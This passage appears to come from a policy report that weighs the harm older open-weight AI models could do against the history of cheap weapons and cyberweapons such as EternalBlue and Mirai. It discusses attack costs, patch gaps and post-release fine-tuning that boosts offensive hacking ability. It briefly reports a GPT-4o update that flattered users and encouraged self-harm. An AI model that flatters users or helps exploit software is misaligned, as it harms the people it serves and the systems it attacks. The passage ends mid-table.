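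The historian David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people used, which was often much older. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, though remembered for its tanks, relied on hundreds of thousands of horses to pull its guns and supplies. Edgerton also distinguishes how widely people use a technology from how much difference it makes, which depends on what they would have used instead. Marginal risk is essentially about that difference, which a count of deaths by weapon cannot measure.

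### The Kalashnikov rifle

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his assault rifle in 1947 for Soviet soldiers, who had to fire and repair it in arctic cold with gloves on. It is less accurate than comparable rifles, has a shorter range and is less safe for the person firing it. It is also simple and rarely fails. The Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) puts the number of Kalashnikov-type rifles at 50 to 100 million, out of 875 million firearms in the world at the time. (The Small Arms Survey is a research institute in Geneva.)

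The same study uses 326 prices that private buyers paid or were quoted for the rifle in 115 countries between 1986 and 2005. The average was $471 overall, $156 in Africa and $927 in Western Europe. Individual prices ranged from $12 to $6,000. The averages are rough because most of the prices come from press and field reports, and more of them come from countries at war or near a war. The average was $402 in the late 1980s and $495 in 2001–05, which does not suggest that the rifle became cheaper as it aged.

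Government controls seem to explain more of the variation in price than age does. The Small Arms Survey found higher prices in countries with effective regulation and lower prices where borders were porous. Killicoat's *Weaponomics*, a World Bank working paper, likewise found that barriers to illicit trade consistently affected prices, while the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered less than one might expect. The two studies rely on the same kind of reports, so they are hardly independent. Still, they suggest that governments could make a weapon harder to get even when it was 50 years old and tens of millions were already in circulation.

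Cheaper rifles were also associated with a higher risk of civil war, even after controlling for other causes of conflict. This is the closest the price data come to showing that the rifles made a difference. A coming war should raise rifle prices, so the effect of war on prices probably doesn't explain the link by itself. But weak states may have both cheap guns and civil wars for reasons that the statistical model does not capture.

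Figures on deaths cover all firearms, not just Kalashnikovs. *Broken Ambitions* (Boo and Hideg, 2024), a paper for the Small Arms Survey, estimates that about 580,000 people died violently in 2021, excluding suicides, and that firearms killed about 260,000 of them, or 45 per cent. Data on which weapons kill people in wars are scarce, so the war portion of the firearms figure is largely an estimate. The UN's Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counted 458,000 homicides that year, compared with 371,000 in *Broken Ambitions*. A summary of UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide* puts the firearms share at 47 per cent, which is about 215,000 deaths, excluding those in war. The true total for firearms may be well above 260,000.

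The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* puts the world's stock at just over one billion guns in 2017, 857 million of them in civilian hands. Dividing that stock by the number of deaths in 2021 gives roughly one violent death a year for every 3,900 guns. Most guns never kill anyone in an act of violence, and the death toll is large only because there are so many guns. Likewise, most downloaded models may never be used to cause harm, but the total harm could still be large because there are so many copies.

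Firearm availability does not explain all violent deaths, though, since more than half of those in 2021 did not involve a firearm. Boo and Hideg found that regions where guns account for a larger share of killings tend to have more killings overall, but this pattern comes mostly from the Americas.

### Homemade bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a homemade bomb, often built from old artillery shells or fertiliser and a simple trigger. IEDs caused more than half of American combat deaths in Iraq. In Afghanistan, they caused 59 per cent of American casualties from 2009 to 2011 (8,680 of 14,627 dead and wounded), according to Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012), which used Pentagon data. The share rose from 56 per cent in 2009 to 63 per cent in 2011.

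The bombs cost far less than the effort to stop them. In 2011 the American radio station KCUR reported that a bomb cost about $30 and that the year's budget for countering them was $2.8 billion. In 2006 the Pentagon was spending almost $3.5 billion a year, according to *No Silver Bullet to Counter Explosive Devices, Head of Anti-IED Office Says* (2006). Iraq had nearly 24,000 IED incidents in 2007, according to *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010), a US military news release from DVIDS. Dividing the 2006 spending by the 2007 incidents gives about $146,000 per incident, nearly 5,000 times the price of a bomb.

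That ratio is crude because the two figures come from different years, some of the money went to Afghanistan, and the price of a bomb leaves out the wages and losses of the people who planted it. But defenders would be at a large disadvantage even if the true ratio were a tenth as large. A count of deaths would leave out this cost, just as a count of successful attacks with older AI models would leave out what companies spend to stop the rest.

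The money did not get insurgents to give up IEDs. The Pentagon's counter-IED agency, the Joint IED Defeat Organization, had hoped to make the bombs so costly and risky to use that insurgents "would move on to something else", as its former director Thomas Metz put it in War on the Rocks. The agency also had trouble measuring its own results. Government auditors found more than 1,300 anti-IED projects across the Pentagon and no ready means of counting them all, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*. Another article from the Center lists projects that the agency dropped, including a device meant to destroy buried bombs with artificial lightning.

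Other measures saved lives. The U.S. Army's *Congress told IEDs will remain 'weapon of choice' for decades* reports that American casualties in Afghanistan fell by more than 40 per cent in a year, partly because soldiers found more bombs before they exploded. The number of bombs there stayed high, but in Iraq it fell, from nearly 24,000 incidents in 2007 to just over 1,100 in the part of 2010 covered by the military's count. Political changes in Iraq probably contributed more to that fall than equipment. Michael Oates, who then led the agency, warned in the DVIDS release that fighting each bomb individually would cost an enormous amount unless fewer people wanted to plant them.

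In the formula for expected harm, detection and armour reduce *s* and *d*, while a political settlement reduces *N*, the number of people who want to attack. When a weapon costs $30 and anyone can make one, there is little hope of reducing *a*.

### Commercial drones

Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, turned hobby drones into bombers by adding a plastic tube and a small motor to release a grenade. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces the group's purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. On one day that year, according to the American general Raymond Thomas, some 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi offensive.

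Yet the drones killed few people, and by September 2017 reported sightings had fallen to seven a month, after Islamic State had lost Mosul and much of its strength. Rassler attributes the campaign's rapid growth to central workshops and what was likely at least a year of planning, as well as to cheap parts. The drones mostly disappeared when the group weakened, although anyone could still buy the same models.

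Small drones, many of which cost only a few hundred dollars, have become the main cause of military casualties in Ukraine. Artillery inflicted about 80 per cent of casualties at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) estimates that the drones' share rose from under 10 per cent that year to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Focus' *Втрати від дронів зросли з 10% до 80%*, which cites Reuters. The Constitution Protection Bureau, a Latvian intelligence service, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of the dead and wounded in both armies to drones in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

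Newer Ukrainian figures fall in the same range. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives official counts of 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them (71 per cent) by drones. Ukraine has an obvious interest in these numbers. Its units also earn points toward drones and other equipment for hits confirmed on video, which may tempt them to credit a drone with a casualty that artillery helped to cause.

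The total of 302,000 since January also calls for caution. It averages about 30,000 a month from drones alone, whereas in the Latvian report Russia's dead and seriously wounded from all causes in 2025 averaged just over 25,000 a month. The fighting may have become deadlier, or the Ukrainian count may be too high. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes a higher figure of 95 per cent to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but that figure refers to strikes, not casualties. The best current estimate of the drones' share of casualties is 70 to 80 per cent, but it relies on information from Ukraine and countries that support it.

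The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that drone strikes also killed at least 1,376 civilians and wounded 10,089 in 2025, more casualties than all other weapons combined and almost three times as many as drones caused in 2024.

These drones are cheap, but unlike the Kalashnikov, they are not an old design. Ifri's *Mapping the MilTech War* distinguishes eight phases in their development over four years. Both armies learned to jam the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2024, drones appeared that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and others began to use image recognition to steer themselves to the target. Ukraine at first defended itself by firing expensive missiles at cheap drones, but it could not afford to continue and turned to gun crews and low-cost interceptor drones. Ifri judges that, away from the front, the costs of attack and defence have moved from a severe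 imbalance to rough parity.

An unmodified radio-controlled drone from 2022 would probably fail today against a unit with good jamming equipment. The war in Ukraine is therefore evidence that cheap weapons can do great harm, but not that they can do so without improvement. This makes drone attacks a contested harm, like computer intrusion, although the old drone would still work against civilians with no jammers.

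### Why some weapons spread

The Kalashnikov's design explains only part of its success. The Small Arms Survey notes that other assault rifles are almost as simple to use but never became nearly as popular. It suggests that the difference is due to *path dependence*, in which a small early advantage grows because switching becomes harder. Copyright did not restrict the Soviet design, and large stocks went to governments and rebels sympathetic to Moscow. People then had reason to keep using the rifle that was already common. If that is right, nobody could have predicted the rifle's spread from its technical qualities alone.

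The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require vast sums and a navy rebuilt around them, so few countries operate them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it. Horowitz attributes much of this to how hard it is to change an older organisation's habits. Islamic State's workshops fit his theory well, as would a criminal gang that downloads a free model but has nobody able to make it part of its work.

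In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin asks which inventions spread to terrorists and rebels. Her main historical cases are dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, and the Kalashnikov. The tools that spread were cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many purposes. They were usually not cutting-edge, because violent groups tended to adopt a technology after others had made it reliable. Cronin also distinguishes closed innovation, such as nuclear research, where a state controls access, from open innovation, where anyone can buy and adapt the results.

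Cronin's account most strongly supports the concern about older models, because an open-weight model has several of the qualities she lists. But her two main cases are weapons that did spread. Horowitz's approach is a useful check because he also examines who failed to adopt an innovation, and why. On his account, the same free model could be dangerous in one group's hands and useless to another.

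The two approaches may matter less as groups learn from one another. According to an article by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, innovations from the war in Ukraine are making it easier for violent extremist groups to use drones at greater scale, speed and range. A small group that learns from others' experiments can avoid some of the organisational effort that Horowitz describes.

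### Old weapons that did less harm than people feared

German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938. More than fifty years later, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained chemists and a purpose-built factory in which it planned to make sarin by the tonne. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people, by the usual count, far fewer than Aum had hoped, and thousands more sought treatment.

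The factory never produced sarin on the planned scale, and the batch used on the trains was impure. Aum also had no good way to spread it, so the attackers punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and left the liquid to evaporate. The sect was rushing because it expected a police raid, and with more time it might have killed many more people. Old knowledge and ample money were not enough to make sarin on the planned scale or spread it well, but luck may also have limited the deaths.

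Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are a finished weapon that spread widely without causing the disasters people feared. States have built hundreds of thousands of them since the 1960s, and many have reached rebels and smugglers. The US State Department has counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit since the 1970s, with about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. Few of the aircraft were large passenger jets. In 2002 attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa and missed. The next year a missile hit a cargo plane over Baghdad, but the crew landed the plane.

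The missiles do work, and they shot down Soviet aircraft in Afghanistan in the 1980s. But their batteries wear out, an attacker has to wait near a flight path, and a small warhead may damage only one engine of a large aircraft. Governments have also bought back or destroyed many old missiles. These controls probably explain part of the low death toll, so the toll does not by itself show that the danger was imaginary.

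Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and much of the physics behind them has been public for decades. Yet only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is known to have built or acquired one. The main obstacle is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce and which states guard closely.

What separates these weapons from the rifle is largely the work that remains after someone has the basic tool or knowledge.

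| Weapon | What an attacker starts with | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov | A finished rifle | Load, aim and fire |
| Roadside bomb | Common materials and a known design | Build it, hide it and set it off |
| Small attack drone | A commercial drone | Arm it, get past any defences and hit the target |
| Shoulder-fired missile | A finished missile, if one is available | Keep it working, get near a flight path and hit an aircraft |
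| Sarin | Published chemistry | Obtain ingredients, make and purify the agent, store it and disperse it |
| Nuclear bomb | Published physics | Obtain fissile material, then design, build and deliver the bomb |

If an attack has *n* steps and every one of them must work, its chance of success is

s = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each *q* is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have worked. Suppose that a plot has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance. It succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. A tool that makes one step certain doubles this to about 6 per cent, and the other 94 per cent of plots still fail. If the attacker cannot obtain an essential material at all, one of the *q*s is zero and no amount of help with the others makes a difference.

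A doubled success rate is serious if many people try or if success would kill thousands. But it also matters whether a tool helps with one step of a long plot or does nearly the whole job. An older AI model that can write a convincing scam message does much of a scammer's work, while one that explains a chemical reaction provides only part of what Aum needed, and a part it already had.

### Selection bias and rare catastrophes

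People mostly study the weapons that killed the most people, which biases the comparison. Suppose that 200 cheap technologies could serve as weapons and ten of them did great harm. Someone who examined only those ten would find that all of them were cheap and might conclude that cheap technologies are dangerous, even though only 5 per cent of the 200 did great harm. The Kalashnikov is good evidence that a cheap, older tool can do enormous damage, but it does not show how likely the next cheap tool is to do the same.

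A fairer test would start with every weapon that became cheap and widely available in a given period, including those hardly anyone remembers, and count how many caused large numbers of deaths. The result would still depend on when the count ended. In 2018, on Rassler's evidence, armed hobby drones had spread quickly and frightened people but killed few. A list of exaggerated fears compiled that year could reasonably have included them. Eight years later, small drones cause most of the casualties in Europe's largest war since 1945. A low death toll so far should therefore be only modest reassurance about shoulder-fired missiles or AI models.

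The historical record is a better guide to frequent, small harms than to rare disasters. Firearms kill hundreds of thousands of people every year, so a few unusual cases barely affect the total. But if an event has the same chance of happening each year and has not happened in *n* years, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its yearly chance is below about 3/*n*. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear bomb in the 81 years since 1945, so the upper limit is about 3.7 per cent a year. If such an attack would kill 100,000 people, that limit means an average of 3,700 deaths a year, far fewer than firearms cause.

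A large enough disaster could reverse that comparison. Imagine a man-made epidemic that kills 10 million people once every 40 years on average. Its long-run toll is 250,000 deaths a year, almost the same as Boo and Hideg's estimate for firearms. Yet with a chance of one in 40 each year, there is a better than one-in-three chance that a particular 40-year period contains no such epidemic at all:

(1 − 1/40)^40 ≈ 0.36.

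Historians who lived in one of those quiet periods might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that guns were a far greater danger than man-made epidemics, because every year they would see hundreds of thousands of deaths from guns and none from such epidemics.

New weapons have also done great harm almost immediately. The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities within four weeks. Common estimates are that the two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. One government caused these deaths with the newest weapon, without a long period of falling prices and wider access beforehand.

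The history of weapons suggests that when a model carries out most of a harmful act and the victims' defences are not improving, older models are likely to account for most of the incidents because more people can use them freely. The history provides little evidence about whether an older or a newer model is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

An older AI model is also far newer than the Kalashnikov was when the price series began. The rifle was about 40 years old by then, and armies, smugglers and rebels had spent those decades spreading it and learning to use it. A model a generation behind the frontier may be cheap and widely available, but it is only months behind, so criminals have had little time to find out what it is good for. In that respect it is closer to the hobby drone of 2016 than to the rifle, and its record of harm so far may be a poor guide to what people will eventually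 do with it.

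## Which features of physical weapons do not carry over to software and models?

The history of weapons is only a partial guide to the harm that older models can do, because a rifle is a physical object and a model is a file. The comparison makes that harm look smaller than it is in some respects and larger in others.

The argument about comparing software to weapons began with exploits, before today's models existed. In May 2017, after a worldwide attack that used a stolen American exploit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* calls such comparisons forced. A company can fix the flaw that an exploit needs but cannot do the same for a missile's target, so an exploit is less dangerous in that respect. It is more dangerous in other ways, because anyone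 can send the code as a text file and hackers can find new flaws in ordinary commercial software. A general-purpose model is even harder to compare to a weapon, because it can write exploits as well as a great deal else.

### Copying, seizing and recalling

Workers had to build each Kalashnikov from steel in a factory, and private buyers paid several hundred dollars for one on average. The developer of an open-weight model pays for training once, and each further copy requires only storage and a download. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 750-gigabyte version of GLM-5.2 in 100 minutes. The rifle took decades to reach tens of millions of owners, while a model can reach nearly everyone who wants it within days. Predictions based on the history of weapons would therefore underestimate how fast models spread.

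The number of copies is a poor guide to the number of users. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. Many of those are probably repeat downloads by automated systems, and a download does not show that anyone ran the model.

Border guards can find a rifle in a lorry, and rifles cost more in countries with effective regulation, which suggests that such controls work. Software or a model can cross the border as a file that guards don't see, and its owner can use it to attack someone in another country without leaving home. Police who seize a computer remove only one copy of the file.

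Recall is a less clear-cut difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Nobody can recall 50 million rifles either, but governments can reduce the number by buying rifles back and melting them down. Deleting a copy of a model achieves almost nothing while people can replace it for free.

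Model weights do not degrade, whereas rifles wear out slowly and the batteries in missiles fail sooner. An old model also becomes cheaper to run as chips improve. Its knowledge does become outdated, because its training data does not include newer software. Users can partly compensate by giving it current documents or a search tool.

Tracing a model is harder than tracing a gun. Most rifles carry a serial number, and examiners can sometimes match a bullet to a barrel. Researchers can mark a model's weights or use them to identify the model it was derived from, but an investigator usually has only the scam email or malicious program that the model produced. Some watermarks appear in a model's output, but Casper and colleagues note that these depend on a special way of generating text, which anyone who runs the model privately can switch off. Criminals still leave the usual traces of online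 crime, such as payments and server records.

### Computing power as ammunition

A copied model is useless without *inference compute*, the processing power needed to run a trained model. Someone with the weights of a very large model but no suitable chips is somewhat like someone with a rifle but no cartridges. Unlike a cartridge, however, a chip can be reused. Compute therefore limits how many attacks a person can run at the same time more than how many they can run in total.

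How tight the limit is depends on what a success is worth. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is

c / p.

AISI estimated that a long GLM-5.2 attack on a simulated network costs about $46. If one attempt in 100 succeeded (an invented figure), each success would cost $4,600. That is small compared with a large company's ransom payment. A fraudster who hopes to take $200 from each victim could not profit at that cost, but fraud needs much less computing. At the same price per token, a scam message of 2,000 tokens costs about a tenth of a cent.

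Attackers can rent the chips. If an H200 costs $3 an hour, the eight in a typical server cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. Attackers can also use stolen accounts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen passwords to run AI models on other people's cloud accounts, and estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Those thieves wanted hosted closed models, but an intruder in a cloud account can often start machines that run an open-weight one. Hijacked home routers would not work because they have far too little memory and the connections between them are slow.

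Comparing the largest models with rifles overstates their harm, because cartridges are cheap and widely available, while data-centre chips are expensive and mostly belong to companies that can refuse a customer. The comparison understates the harm from small models, since many people already own a graphics card that can run one.

Each rifle also needs a person to fire it, whereas one person can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow. Skill is harder to compare. Almost anyone can learn to fire a Kalashnikov quickly, but setting up a 750-gigabyte model on rented machines takes experience with servers. Once the model is running, however, it can supply skills that its user lacks, such as programming or fluent English, which a rifle cannot do.

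### A fixed flaw that still did great damage

A rifle has the same effect on an unprotected body today as it had in 1947, whereas an exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs the fix. This often makes software less dangerous than weapons as it ages, but the history of EternalBlue shows that the protection can take a long time to arrive.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The agency reportedly used the exploit for more than five years. EternalBlue let an intruder run code on another computer without that computer's user clicking on anything, so it was well suited to a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

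| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a fix | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya worm begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Business Matters reported that it spread to more than 150 countries. Common estimates are 200,000 to 300,000 infected computers and losses of several hundred million dollars to $4 billion. It would have done more damage if Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had not registered a web address that the worm checked before spreading. The worm was programmed to stop if the address responded.

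England's National Health Service (NHS) had been warned well before the WannaCry attack. The National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* found that officials told hospital trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from old software such as Windows XP. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, then sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to install the fix. But the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017). The attack affected at least 81 of 236 trusts and infected another 603 NHS organisations, 595 of them family doctors' practices.

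In *NHS cyber attack*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, estimates that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments in a week because of the WannaCry attack. STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* adds that 139 of the cancelled appointments were for possible cancer and that five hospitals diverted ambulances. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, and the law firm Penningtons notes in *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack* that Microsoft's March updates would have protected them. Obsolete machines that nobody could fix were therefore not the main problem. The firm reported that the cost was impossible to calculate, though the health department later estimated it at £92 million.

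NotPetya came six weeks after WannaCry, which had been front-page news worldwide. It entered companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread within their networks using EternalBlue and passwords stolen from infected machines. With a stolen administrator's password, it could also take over computers patched against EternalBlue, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole company. Microsoft's early count was 12,500 exposed computers in Ukraine, with infections in 64 other countries. That count was clearly incomplete, because the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Some of that damage would have happened without EternalBlue, because NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords.

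The time between the publication of a software fix and its arrival on users' machines is the *patch gap*. A simple model shows why it matters for so long. Suppose that a share *u* of machines never gets the fix, and that half of the remaining unprotected machines get it every *h* days. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is

v = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h).

If 5 per cent of machines never get Microsoft's fix and the number of other vulnerable machines halves every 30 days (both figures are invented), 29 per cent of machines are vulnerable on the day WannaCry starts, 13 per cent on the day NotPetya starts, and just over 5 per cent a year after the fix's release. Five per cent of 100 million machines is 5 million, and a worm finds them by trying every address. In August 2018, almost 17 months after the release, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

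A publicly available tool that relied on an already fixed flaw did billions of dollars of damage, which supports the concern about older models. But the case is poor evidence of what amateurs would have done with the tool, because a leading intelligence agency built it and other states put it to its most destructive use. American and British officials attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence.

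### How quickly cyberweapons lose their value

The political scientist Max Smeets argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons can do harm for less time than other weapons. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when he wrote. A cyberweapon can become useless once the maker of the target's software fixes the flaw it exploits and the target installs the fix. Smeets compared a cyberweapon to a financial option because its owner can use it at any time, but it may suddenly become worthless if someone else uses the same flaw first.

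According to Smeets, how quickly a cyberweapon loses its effectiveness depends partly on the type of flaw it exploits, how the attacker reaches that flaw and what the code does once inside. It also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. A worm that hits hundreds of thousands of machines attracts attention immediately, while a spy who uses an exploit on a few targets may keep it for years. Smeets concludes that this decay favours great powers. It may also explain why states use destructive cyberweapons less often than spying tools.

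The decay is slow enough that a cyberweapon can be used more than once, contrary to popular belief. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists what a victim has to do to stop one from working: notice the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, then write a fix and install it. Until then, the attacker can use the same code against other targets or the same one again. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software makers had not known about. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter did not survive 18 months. EternalBlue's five years of secret use fit this pattern. Whether a flaw has been discovered matters more than how old the exploit is, and publication speeds up decay by alerting everyone who could fix the flaw.

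Publication did not have that effect on Mirai. Mirai broke into cheap internet-connected devices, mainly routers, cameras and video recorders, by trying common factory logins from a list of 62 username and password pairs. It joined them into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines, which its operators used to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and 600,000 at its peak.

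The source code for the Mirai botnet malware appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Within about two weeks, new botnets had overtaken the original. By the following February, researchers had found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common and 48 different password lists. At least for a while, copying the code was enough to build a large botnet. The largest, judging by traffic at one big internet provider, showed no sign of technical improvement, while one that changed rapidly ranked only 19th of the 33.

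Mirai exploited weak passwords on devices from dozens of manufacturers, so no single company could fix the problem. The devices had no easy way to be updated, and most owners never noticed that anything was wrong. In October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a botnet called Aisuru, built on the leaked Mirai code, sent 29.6 terabits of data per second at a test server, about 48 times the flood that had taken KrebsOnSecurity itself offline in 2016. Aisuru had about 300,000 devices, no more than Mirai usually had. Most of the increase probably came from more powerful devices and faster home connections, so an old design became more harmful partly because the devices and networks it used had improved.

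Arrests and seizures have not ended the problem. When American authorities seized the control servers of a rival botnet, Rapper Bot, in August 2025, the remaining botnets divided up its devices. An engineer at the network company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that cleaned devices are generally infected again within minutes of being reconnected.

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices, and The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes them all as variants of Mirai. Kimwolf had also used a newer flaw to reach devices behind home firewalls. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security company's disclosure of that flaw in January slowed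 Kimwolf's spread only "somewhat".

### A model is not an exploit

Smeets's argument depends on a cyberweapon being tied to a particular flaw, and a general-purpose model is not. Smeets quotes a security researcher who calls himself the Grugq, who contrasts giving a man an unknown exploit, which lasts a day, with teaching him to trick people into giving up their passwords: "teach a man to phish and he'll have access for life". A capable open-weight model is more like the lesson than the exploit, because if it finds a flaw and the software maker fixes it, the model can look for another.

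Smeets argues that great powers benefit from the decay of exploits because they can afford to keep replacing them. A model that produces new exploits cheaply weakens that advantage by making replacement affordable for smaller groups. Someone with a downloaded model also loses nothing by using it, whereas using a secret exploit risks giving it away.

But a model's supply of flaws can run low. Let *F* be the number of unfixed flaws, in the software people use, that a particular old model can find and exploit. Suppose that new software adds *g* such flaws each month, and that defenders fix a share *r* of the existing ones each month. The total settles at the level where additions equal fixes:

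g = rF, so F = g / r.

With 100 new flaws a month and 20 per cent of unfixed flaws fixed each month, the number of unfixed flaws, *F*, settles at 500. One patch lowers it only to 499. If defenders fix flaws twice as fast, *F* falls to 250. If software makers run the same model on all new code before releasing it, the number of new flaws a month, *g*, approaches zero and the old model gradually runs out of flaws to exploit. Smeets's argument would then apply to the model too, but the decay would be spread over thousands of fixes instead of one.

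*F* also depends on the model's own ability. Kimi K3 never reached the stage of running its own code in the ExploitBench tests of Chrome, so its *F* for that browser may be close to zero. It may be much larger for the badly written software in a cheap router. A fix works only once it is installed, so the patch gap keeps an old model useful, just as it kept EternalBlue useful.

### Improvement after release

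People can improve a published model considerably and cheaply, whereas an old rifle with a better sight remains much the same weapon. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ways to improve a model, including fine-tuning, tools such as a web browser, better prompts, software that lets copies of a model divide up a task, and generating many answers and choosing the best.

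To compare these methods, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well after an enhancement as an ordinary model trained with *C′*, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The review estimated that GPT-4's training compute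 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning it would cost $500,000 at 1 per cent and $5,000 at 0.01 per cent, which was sometimes enough.

Some improvements make a model more expensive to run. One method had a model produce 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model choose among them. This improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. An attacker can therefore get more out of an old model by spending more to run it, which corresponds to using more ammunition in the earlier comparison.

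Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's experiments and were not highly confident in any single one. The gains were often confined to one kind of task. Developers have since built many of the same methods into their models before release, so a 2026 model would probably gain less from them.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues let an open-weight model improve itself on a set of practice hacking exercises. They raised its success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting rate, using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip that would cost perhaps $25 to rent for that long. The exercises were easy by professional standards, and a low success rate can still be low after a 40 per cent improvement. Even after OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible,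 the model performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

How many months of progress might an enhancement be worth? Suppose that effective training compute at the frontier, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A fivefold gain then equals

12 × log 5 / log 10 ≈ 8.4 months.

That would be enough to cancel the whole lag if closed models stayed the same, but closed developers use the same methods on their own models, so an open-weight model that gains eight months may be no closer to the frontier than before. This limits the danger for contested harm but not for threshold harm, because a model that was just short of the threshold at release can cross it later without a new release. Casper and colleagues call such unused ability a "capability overhang" and say that researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

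The comparison with rifles therefore understates the harm. Drones are a better comparison, because users on the front line have kept improving them with cheap parts and shared designs.

### The same tool in defenders' hands

A software company with access to the attacker's model can use it to find and remove the flaw the attacker is looking for. The company writes the fix once, and millions of customers can install it at almost no cost. A rifle does not protect its owner in this way, because the owner can still be shot. On this point, comparing models to weapons overstates the harm.

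Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open-weight model depends on more than access to it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sets out forty-four ways in which AI might change cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer, since AI will help attackers in some respects, help defenders in others, and leave some things unchanged. A bank that controls its software and employs engineers can use an open-weight model on its own code, but the owner of a £30 security camera can't, and the camera's manufacturer may no longer exist.

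The last column of the table gives the direction of the error for someone who assumes that an open-weight model behaves like a rifle.

| Feature | Rifle | Open-weight model | The comparison makes harm look |
|---|---|---|---|
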